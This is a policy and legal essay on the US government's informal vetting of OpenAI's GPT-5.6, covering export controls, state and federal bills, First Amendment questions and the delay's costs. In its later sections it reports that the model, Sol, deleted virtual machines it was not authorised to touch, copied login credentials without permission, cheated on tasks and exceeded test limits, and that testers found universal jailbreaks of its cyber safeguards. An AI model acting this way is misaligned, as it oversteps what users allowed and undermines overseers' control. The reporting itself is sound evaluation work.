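California's SB 53 lets developers release models without anyone's permission, but they must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and the state can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that such a law should first produce evidence, because rules may lock in bad policy if written too early and leave people exposed if written too late. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

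SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It gave California no power to delay the launch, but it requires the kind of safety documentation from which outsiders learned most of what they know about the model's risks. The federal vetting delayed the launch and produced no published findings. Even so, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues do not think disclosure will always be enough, and Amodei, whose company supported SB 53, had decided by June that it was time for binding rules.

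The FRONTIER Act would override the transparency, audit and incident-reporting provisions of all three state laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal reporting duties, the ban on state ones could survive. Khan saw a similar danger in OpenAI's blueprint. Congress can override state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests meant to replace them.

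### GPT-5.6 under two of the proposals

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force on 26 June, the decision would have belonged to Lutnick, as Commerce Secretary. He would have had to state in writing that GPT-5.6 posed a present or impending risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Helping someone develop a cyber weapon counts as contributing if the help is "not publicly available".

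Lutnick could probably have written such a finding for Sol. The bill requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but gives no minimum probability, and one bad cyberattack can do a billion dollars of damage. Proving the finding at a hearing would have been harder. OpenAI could have pointed to Sol's failures in the browser tests and to Irregular's conclusion that Sol was little better at hacking than the public GPT-5.5, though the government might have had classified evidence to the contrary. Such a finding seems hard to write for Luna, the weakest of the three models, so Luna would probably have gone on sale at once.

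Under the bill, a provisional order dated 26 June could have run until 10 August, but OpenAI waited only until 9 July. A company that expects to satisfy officials within a fortnight may prefer informal vetting to a hearing it would probably win, and the bill might not stop officials from offering that choice. It would bar other ways of restricting a model, but a launch that a company limits at the government's request may not count as a restriction. With the bill in force, OpenAI would at least have known what order the government could lawfully impose if it refused, and for how long.

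Anthropic's framework would have made an outside evaluator's report the main evidence. If the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe with the safeguards switched on, the agency could have acted, though in the stricter version of the framework it would have had to persuade a judge. No published evaluation of GPT-5.6 reached that conclusion. The agency might have had a better case about OpenAI's paperwork, because in its safety report of 26 June OpenAI vouched for the safeguards only during the preview. But OpenAI would presumably have written a different report for a public launch.

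For urgent cases, the framework proposes a temporary restriction that lapses unless a court upholds it within a set period, but does not specify how long that period should be. Under this framework, OpenAI could have requested fast-track review and complained if officials had treated a similarly capable model more leniently.

Neither proposal directly addresses the argument that defenders need a head start, which would apply even to a model that passed every safety test. Under Anthropic's stricter version, a court would have no grounds to hold back a model that passed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could hold it back only by describing the lack of a head start as an imminent catastrophe. Legislators who want staggered releases to help defenders would need to write a separate rule, with its own time limit and public criteria for who gets access first.

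### Would a law protect the biggest companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most detailed proposals, are also among the most likely to be able to afford to comply with them. When Amodei published his June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would face new accusations of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Khan wrote that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint would work as a "tollbooth" for any startup about to reach the frontier. OpenAI promised not to burden small firms, but it didn't say where the threshold would be or who would pay.

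Other proposals do include figures, and they put the heaviest requirements on the largest companies. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train very large models and have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup with no revenue that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report on its models and on serious incidents. It would need an annual audit only after taking in more than $50 million and spending at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Continuous outside verification would apply to roughly five companies.

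Exempting small firms can leave dangerous models unregulated. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models become cheaper to train, more of them will fall outside the rules. The AI Kill Switch Act determines coverage by revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Mowshowitz supports the bill but reads this test as excluding every new model at launch, and he thinks the first day is the most dangerous.

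The thresholds also don't address Khan's deeper worry about who designs the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it measures, using data they supply. An established developer could then shape the definition of a dangerous model without any change to the statute. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection because it would require officials to publish draft rules and take comments, and verifying organisations to prove their independence from the industry.

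A startup could comment on a proposed rule like anyone else. Under the informal system it would have to get a meeting, while Altman could discuss GPT-5.6 with the Commerce Secretary in person. Large companies would have advantages either way, but a smaller competitor can read a published rule and sue over it.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a different complaint because they cannot recall a model after releasing it. Some of their supporters see any federal release power as a threat to open models, even if the first version of the law exempts them. Mowshowitz thinks their demands are incompatible because no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophic misuse.

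## Whether OpenAI could have refused

No law stopped OpenAI from putting GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT on 26 June. The two White House offices that asked for a smaller launch cited no legal power to require one. But an open launch might not have lasted, because the Commerce Department had forced a rival's models offline two weeks earlier and could have tried to do the same to OpenAI.

Fable 5 is the only indication of what might have happened if OpenAI had refused, and the order against it came within hours of Anthropic's refusal to withdraw it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays a senior White House official's remark to Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and used export controls only as "a last resort". The official was defending the order, but other developers could also read the remark as a description of what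 happens when a company refuses.

A second order could have come just as fast. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to sign off on an order of this kind (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI, which he said assessed the risks of models for the department, was already testing GPT-5.6 in June.

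Officials might still have let an open launch stand. OpenAI had been showing them the model for about a month, and they had just let the company release an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. A second shutdown would also have been awkward for them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that a long ban on even one frontier model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

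### The power the government had just used

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, where it is going and who will use it.

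Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company also exports technology or source code when it releases it to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the law treats the designs as exported to India, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States. The bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that reveals the technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of it.

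BIS usually changes these rules by publishing new ones. To act at once, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often came before a public rule on the same subject.

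Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was much broader. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

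Both grounds have gaps. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, Canadians included. The statute requires interagency review and public notice before officials label something an emerging technology, and four members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether his department had done both. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary. He was describing "is informed" letters in general, so he left open whether a letter that relies on this section of the statute needs those steps.

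A letter about GPT-5.6 would probably have relied on the same two grounds, and OpenAI could have attacked both. But its best argument would have been that people who use a model over the internet do not receive an export.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Three days after the order against Anthropic, Rozenshtein distinguished three things officials might be trying to control: a model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any use of it.

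The weights fit the rules best, because they are the technology itself. But OpenAI's customers never receive the weights. They send a prompt to a server and get an answer back, so a control on weights would not have affected ChatGPT's users. It would mainly have affected OpenAI's own foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warned that in Anthropic's case such a control might lock out some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

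Export controls apply less clearly to a model's dangerous answers. If a model writes code for breaking into a system, that code might count as information necessary to use a controlled item. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. A ban on all foreign use also covers harmless requests, such as those for recipes or homework help. Rozenshtein wrote that to justify such a ban, the government would have to argue that the developer's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. Officials could have made that argument about GPT-5.6 on 26 June, because they had not finished testing its safeguards.

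The claim that any remote use is an export has the least support. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website after the order against Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review essay also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

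The government's best reply would be that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival developer asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this. The essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes do this, but the deemed-export rule excludes object code anyway. Distillation is also a better reason to stop a customer who sends millions of automated queries than one who wants help with a spreadsheet.

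Congress has considered filling this gap with the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary determined that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In a speech reproduced by Capitol Releases, the bill's sponsor, New York Republican Michael Lawler, told the House that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items".

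Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that the Commerce Department lacked this power in June. That is a reasonable inference, though a government lawyer could reply that legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and that a vote in one chamber does not change the law. The bill's supporters also had a different problem in mind. FDD Action, an advocacy group, was still urging the bill's passage the day before the GPT-5.6 preview. Its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), gives the example of foreign adversaries renting advanced AI chips that they are not allowed to buy.

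Even with the bill in force, export controls would reach only foreign users. The limited preview also kept GPT-5.6 from American companies with American staff, so officials asked OpenAI for more than they could have ordered under any reading of export law. An export order might have had nearly the same effect in practice, because Anthropic had to shut off everyone when it could not tell which users were foreign. But Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the shutdown to let it collect users' nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. OpenAI might have tried to build a service for Americans only instead of agreeing to a list of 20 customers.

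Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the government could not have required a permit without relying on export law. Executive Order 14409 cites no statute that would support a permit system, and the essay predicts that any attempt to run one without a plausible statute would be "immediately frustrated by the courts". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion through the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance.

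This argument is strong against a general permit rule. It is weaker against a letter to one company, because the Commerce Department can cite the export-control statute, and Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least "facially plausible". It barely applies to a request, which creates no rule for a judge to strike down, so the government's mildest method carried the least risk in court.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

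OpenAI could also have invoked the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Holding back a model until officials are satisfied looks like a prior restraint, but only if the model, or what people do with it, is speech.

The closest case dates from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get a government licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A district court agreed that software could be speech. Mark and Scher explain that the appeal judges did not extend that view to object code, because it instructs a machine and communicates nothing to a person. The case never became binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its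 weights, which are only numbers to a human reader.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that fought the old controls on encryption, argues that export controls on AI models raise the same concerns, because people need access to good tools to express themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, discussed a lawsuit that sought to cut one person off from ChatGPT. It said that OpenAI may drop a user whenever it likes, but a court order to do so would raise a First Amendment question.

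That reasoning would help OpenAI, since the whole public had no access to GPT-5.6 during the preview. Officials could answer that everyone still had GPT-5.5, so nobody lost the ability to write or publish, and people only went without a better tool for thirteen days.

If a court accepted that speech was involved, the vetting would be hard to defend. Mark and Scher think the government may limit customers' access to a model if it follows a proper procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film licensing, the Supreme Court set out the requirements for such a procedure: the censor must decide quickly, a court must review a refusal promptly, and the censor must prove that the film is unlawful. Customer vetting had no deadline and no route to a judge, and the burden was on OpenAI to satisfy the officials. These defects would count against the government even if it was right about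 the danger.

### When a request becomes a threat

The government could argue that it did not restrain OpenAI, because OpenAI agreed. The Supreme Court has considered that defence twice. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young readers. The commission could not punish anyone, but it reminded the distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited them to ask what they had done about the books. The Court held the system unconstitutional. According to Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026), officials move from persuasion to coercion when their suggestions are "tantamount to commands".

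The second case, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), arose when a New York financial regulator pressed insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association. The Court ruled unanimously for the NRA, as Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) recounts, holding that the group had plausibly alleged coercion. The test is whether a reasonable person would understand the official's words, in context, as a threat of government action. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the listener, how the listener took the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

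Accounts differ on how forcefully the government pressed OpenAI. OpenAI wrote of a "request", and Altman called the talks collaborative. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, relaying The Information's reporting, says that OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release when Commerce Secretary Lutnick called Altman and warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* describes Lutnick as "advising against even that tentative launch". The difference between a warning and advice would matter to a court. In both accounts, Lutnick objected to the limited release, so an open release would have defied him outright.

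Lutnick's power is the best evidence of coercion. Twelve days before he called Altman, he had signed the order against Anthropic, which had worked even if it was legally weak. The two White House offices could not have ordered OpenAI to do anything, but the Rhode Island commission also lacked the power to give orders.

OpenAI's reaction fits both readings. It gave up its planned open launch and complained in public, which a company might do because it felt threatened or because it valued good relations with the government above two weeks of sales. Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, but a company that fears a regulator has good reason to say that.

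No published account describes an official telling OpenAI in June what would happen if it refused. The closest evidence is Kessler's testimony in July, when Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler, an official with power over exports, replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the executive order. But GPT-5.6 was already on sale, and Kessler was talking about future models, so his answer cannot show what OpenAI heard in June.

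These facts might be enough to start a lawsuit, because the NRA only had to make a plausible allegation at that stage. To win, OpenAI would need to prove what Lutnick said and what he meant by it.

OpenAI would also have to show that officials wanted to suppress speech. The Rhode Island commission disliked certain books, and the NRA said the regulator disliked its promotion of guns. By every account, the officials who dealt with OpenAI were worried about hacking, not about any opinion GPT-5.6 might express. A judge could find that the officials had coerced OpenAI and still reject a First Amendment claim.

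On 27 August, in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government's views on the military use of AI (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government had told the court that it could no longer trust Anthropic, citing its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The ruling would have been a close precedent for OpenAI if officials had punished it for complaining about the vetting, but would have helped much less if they had restricted GPT-5.6 because OpenAI launched it.

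### Pressure without a legal order

Anthropic's case also shows how much the government can do to a company before a court stops it. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models without the restrictions it wanted. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic across the federal government at 3.47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline.

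Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. A similar ban would have seriously threatened OpenAI, because Microsoft and Amazon, which provide it with computing power, are defence contractors. A preliminary injunction blocked the sanctions on Anthropic before the final ruling, but the final ruling came six months after the ban, far longer than the delay of a few weeks that OpenAI was deciding whether to accept.

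Some of the government's leverage was legal. The court noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so the Pentagon could have stopped buying from OpenAI without making any claim about supply chains. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon had been worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had a contract for classified systems that it could lose, and it would need the same officials' goodwill when it finished its next model.

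OpenAI may also have been thinking about investors. Gizmodo cited a New York Times report, published the day before the preview, that OpenAI might delay its IPO until the following year. The report gave market conditions as the main reason, and Gizmodo only suspected that relations with the government played a part. Still, a company preparing to sell shares would not have wanted to explain to investors why the government had just shut down its best product.

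OpenAI had some leverage. The Pentagon had already broken with Anthropic, so a quarrel with OpenAI would have left it with fewer suppliers of frontier models. Officials also wanted developers to join a voluntary framework that did not yet exist, and a second forced shutdown would have given them a reason not to.

The essay on the chokepoint state also argues that companies cooperate partly out of self-interest, not only out of fear. Large developers gain from a close partnership with the White House, it argues, because they help write the rules and can present themselves as the responsible members of the industry. OpenAI wanted to help design the framework. On this view, it accepted a delay it disliked partly in return for influence over the procedure its competitors would also have to follow.

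By 26 June, Fable had been offline for two weeks with no date for its return. It was offline for eighteen days in total, while OpenAI's preview lasted thirteen. OpenAI had good arguments for ignoring the request and would probably have won a lawsuit about remote access. But if an open launch had led to an order like the one Anthropic received, GPT-5.6 would probably have reached the public later than it did. HSF Kramer similarly advised its clients that negotiation might get a company faster and better results than a court case, and that the threat of export controls made it risky to stay out of the voluntary review.

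OpenAI could also have refused only part of the request. It could have accepted the delay but withheld its customers' names, or released the weaker Luna and held back Sol. There is no public record of whether it proposed a compromise like these. If it did and officials refused, that would suggest the request was firmer than OpenAI implied in its announcement.

### Whether anyone sued

No lawsuit over the vetting of GPT-5.6 is publicly known. Anthropic chose not to challenge the export controls in court, although it was already suing over the Pentagon's sanctions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, challenged the controls in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It said that losing Fable had done its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

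Legion argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute, and that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers exempts from the president's control. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question or on whether using a hosted model is an export.

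Short restrictions are hard to litigate because judges will not usually decide a dispute that has ended. They make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and always end too soon for a ruling. OpenAI could perhaps have used that exception, since it expected officials to look at its next model too. But by then it had its public release and little reason to sue officials who had just stopped objecting.

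A customer left off the list would have faced a different difficulty, proving that OpenAI would have served it in June if officials had not stepped in. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away people who said that officials had pressured social media companies into removing posts, because they could not show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals. Altman's statement that OpenAI had planned an open launch would have helped the customer, but in its safety report the company vouched for the safeguards only during the preview, which could suggest that it would have limited access anyway.

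### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be a record of Lutnick's call to Altman and the messages between OpenAI and the offices that made the request. An email that mentioned export controls, or a draft "is informed" letter about GPT-5.6, would be close to proof that OpenAI agreed under threat. A note in which an official told OpenAI that it could launch anyway would be good evidence for the White House's account.

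Members of Congress have asked for some of this. The four House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, a week before the news about GPT-5.6, and asked whether he had sent, or planned to send, similar letters to other developers. They wanted an answer by 26 June, which turned out to be the day the preview began. In an August letter, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer to change a model and raise the prospect of export controls if it does not. They also asked how the administration records such demands, including informal ones, to comply with public records laws.

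If another developer refused a similar request, its treatment would be more informative than any document. If it released its model and suffered no consequences, it would be much easier to believe that OpenAI's cooperation was "voluntary", provided that officials were seriously worried about the model and were not anxious to keep the developer as a supplier.

A ruling that remote use is not an export would take away the government's main threat, though not its power as a customer. But if the Senate passed the Remote Access Security Act, the Commerce Department would have a much stronger legal basis for cutting off a model's foreign users, and a developer would find the department's requests harder to refuse.

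## What the delay gained and what it cost

OpenAI went along with the request and delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by thirteen days. It published a safety report at the start and end of that period, so outsiders can see some of what changed. The costs are harder to assess because nobody has published figures for lost sales or lost customers.

### What changed between the two safety reports

The clearest change is in OpenAI's own assessment of its safeguards. OpenAI judged them sufficient "for the preview period" on 26 June and for general release on 9 July. The table shows the evidence it gave each time.

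| Evidence on cyber safeguards | Report of 26 June | Report of 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for jailbreaks | Best attack cut from 10% success to zero | Same result |
| Attacks by private security firms | No section | Four firms, from 3 June; OpenAI fixed everything they found |
| Attacks by the UK AI Security Institute | No section | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| Risky content the monitor caught, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
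| Risky content caught in users' prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Risky content caught in the model's answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |

The automated search result is the same in both reports, so OpenAI had it before the preview began. The monitoring system got slightly better at spotting dangerous prompts and slightly worse at spotting dangerous answers. These shifts are small enough to be noise, and OpenAI doesn't explain them or say how many examples it tested.

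The British results are more informative. The institute's testers attacked the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs in response. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the wording of its policy, which a real attacker could not. In every round they found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. Some of these let the model work through long jobs such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

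This is the best published argument for the delay. If OpenAI had launched openly on 26 June, some of those jailbreaks might have worked on a model that anyone could use. But OpenAI doesn't date the rounds, so it may have made some of the repairs before the preview started.

The results also make the government's standard harder to understand. On 12 June officials ordered restrictions on Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. Less than four weeks later they stopped objecting to GPT-5.6, although another government's testers had broken its safeguards in every round and expected to break them again. Officials may have been satisfied that OpenAI was repairing each jailbreak quickly, or CAISI may have had better results. Officials may also have learned from the Fable dispute that no developer could offer them a model without jailbreaks.

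The four private firms worked for more than a month, and at most a little over a third of that time was during the preview. OpenAI would probably have kept them on after an open launch, since it continued outside testing once the model was public. The delay therefore mainly meant that OpenAI made more of its repairs before the public release.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it had worked with expert organisations and trusted partners during the preview to "pressure-test defenses and strengthen safeguards". It didn't list the improvements, but the second safety report added, as one of its main points, that OpenAI was now taking "a more conservative approach" and that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models.

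That may be one of the "many changes" Altman mentioned on launch day. But the comparison is with earlier models, so we can't tell from it how much stricter Sol became between 26 June and 9 July. OpenAI acknowledged that stricter blocking would interfere with some harmless work, and let ChatGPT and Codex users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. It also warned that blocking too much is itself a security risk, because defenders may be unable to test their systems while attackers continue using other tools.

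The second report also describes new conditions for individual security professionals who want fewer restrictions. They would need stronger account security, and OpenAI would take extra steps to keep out "high-risk entities" and users in high-risk places. These conditions are consistent with the officials' interest in the customer list, but OpenAI doesn't say that officials asked for them, and it may have planned them earlier.

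OpenAI also narrowed one of its claims. In June it had written that its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. In one passage in July, it claimed only that they were better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. The British testers may have prompted the change. In their simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 had succeeded in two. The testers concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and it already had access.

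### Gains that nobody published

CAISI has not published its results for GPT-5.6, although it released an evaluation of a Chinese model only weeks earlier. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI compared that model with American ones on ability and price. The delay achieved more than the record shows if CAISI's staff found a serious weakness in GPT-5.6 and OpenAI fixed it, and less if they found nothing.

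There is also no published count of the flaws that preview customers found or fixed, so outsiders can't tell whether defenders used their head start. Software companies usually announce security fixes when they release them, but outsiders can't connect those fixes to the preview without knowing who the customers were. The early customers quoted in the launch announcement include Cursor and Lovable, which both make software development tools. Cursor's president praised the model's persistence and efficiency, and a founder of Lovable said it completed work in about 25% fewer steps. Both men described commercial benefits, and neither mentioned a security fix.

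The public examples of new flaws came from testing OpenAI had already reported on 26 June. Sol had found one in a widely used database system that let users with read-only access change or delete data, and another in a common mobile operating system that let a malicious app read other apps' private data. Discoveries like these show why a head start could be valuable, but they don't show that the thirteen-day delay led to any.

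Other evaluations were also finished too early to count as gains from the delay. METR (2026) published its assessment on the day the preview began. METR estimates the length of software task, measured by the time a person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if it counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. The July report repeated OpenAI's June summary of this work, so the question was still publicly unsettled after thirteen more days.

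### A limit on customers, not on development

Customer vetting controlled who outside OpenAI could use GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's own staff could still use it, and they did so heavily. During internal testing, the average researcher who used GPT-5.6 generated more than twice as much text and code with it each day as researchers ever had with GPT-5.5. OpenAI described the model as its strongest yet for speeding up AI research, with uses including diagnosing failures, running experiments and improving the systems that train other models.

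Some of the model's known misbehaviour also happened inside OpenAI. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, shut down work in progress on them and may have destroyed unsaved changes. In another, to keep a job running, it copied stored login credentials to a different machine without the user's permission. OpenAI found that Sol took actions of this severity more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

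A list of approved customers cannot prevent harm that models cause during testing, because no customer is involved. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation broke into an outside company's systems. Evaluators outside OpenAI have had smaller problems. In the British tests that OpenAI reported at launch, Sol ran code on an external service when given an impossible task, which set off a security alert. In a later British exercise, which began on 25 July, testers identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test. OpenAI disclosed that two of these events involved Sol.

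Limiting customers is a reasonable way to deal with jailbreaks, because fewer users can attempt them, but it is a poor way to slow AI development. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), written during the preview, argues that clamping down just before release "doesn't control or slow down the frontier of development". Clamping down then may even widen the gap between what a developer has and what everyone else can examine. For thirteen days, OpenAI's researchers could build on GPT-5.6 while most independent researchers could not study it.

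Officials could reply that they never set out to slow development. Their stated concerns were hackers and foreign intelligence services, both of which would have needed access to the model. But someone who worries mainly about AI systems acting on their own, or helping to create more powerful ones faster, should count little of the delay as a gain.

### The revenue argument

Dean Ball made the best-known argument about the delay's cost on the day the preview began, in an essay that Willison quoted. The first of its two parts is about timing. Frontier models are very expensive to train, and developers earn back a significant share of that expense in the few months when a model is widely available and still among the best. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window", Ball wrote.

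The second part is that companies are building enormous data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services to almost the whole world. Ball wrote that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access".

The timing argument applies to GPT-5.6, but the thirteen-day delay lost OpenAI only the extra income it would have earned from the new models, because subscribers kept paying for ChatGPT and businesses could still buy GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not said how much that was. Some customers will have waited and then bought the same service in July. Mowshowitz's point that the first few weeks of a delay are mostly free also applies to any preparation OpenAI still had to do, though Altman said an open launch had been the plan.

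The delay may have hurt OpenAI most in its competition with Anthropic. Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market until 1 July, so an open launch on 26 June would have given OpenAI about five days to sell its newest model while Fable was unavailable. Instead, Fable was back on sale for eight days before the public could use GPT-5.6. By OpenAI's account, Sol came within one point of Fable on a broad index of AI ability, at roughly half the estimated cost. If so, customers who needed a frontier model in early July also lost a cheaper option.

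Ball's argument about data centres was a warning about where the policy might lead, and it is much weaker when applied to a thirteen-day preview. Investors plan for years of demand, and a short wait before a worldwide release barely shrinks the market. The argument would matter if limited access became permanent, or if foreign governments concluded that they could no longer rely on American models.

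### How much of a lead is thirteen days?

Supporters of a fast release often worry about Chinese developers, whose best models are mostly open-weight. Estimates of the American lead depend on who measures it and how. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with unpublished questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public tests. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

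In June, open-weight models were commonly estimated to be about nine months behind closed ones. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The two figures rest on different tests, so they don't necessarily show that the lead shrank by two thirds, but they are still useful as upper and lower estimates.

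Suppose an American developer finishes a model 274 days, or about nine months, before a rival can match it. If the developer releases the model immediately, it has all 274 days on the market before the rival catches up. If officials delay the release by 13 days, it has 261, which shortens the public lead by about 5%.

Now suppose the developer finishes its next model on day 180, and the rival matches it on day 454. Officials again take 13 days, so the developer releases the model on day 193 and again leads by 261 days. The developer loses 13 days of sales with each release, but its lead doesn't shrink by another 13 days each time, because it keeps working on the next model while the finished one waits.

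| Lead over the rival | Share lost to a 13-day delay | Share lost to a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months (June estimate) | 5% | 11% |
| Three months (Raschka, December) | 14% | 33% |

Executive Order 14409 allows a government preview of up to thirty days, but the public could wait longer than that in total. If a developer ran part of the review while still preparing its launch, the review would add less delay.

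The example holds only if the delay stays the same and development continues at full speed. If each review took longer than the last, the lead would shrink each time. If lost sales left a developer unable to fund its next training run, the second model would also be late, and the delays would add up. The thirteen-day delay seems unlikely to have caused either problem at OpenAI, where researchers had the model throughout.

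A delay could also do less harm than the table suggests. If a rival relies on distillation and can start only once the model is public, holding the model back delays the rival too.

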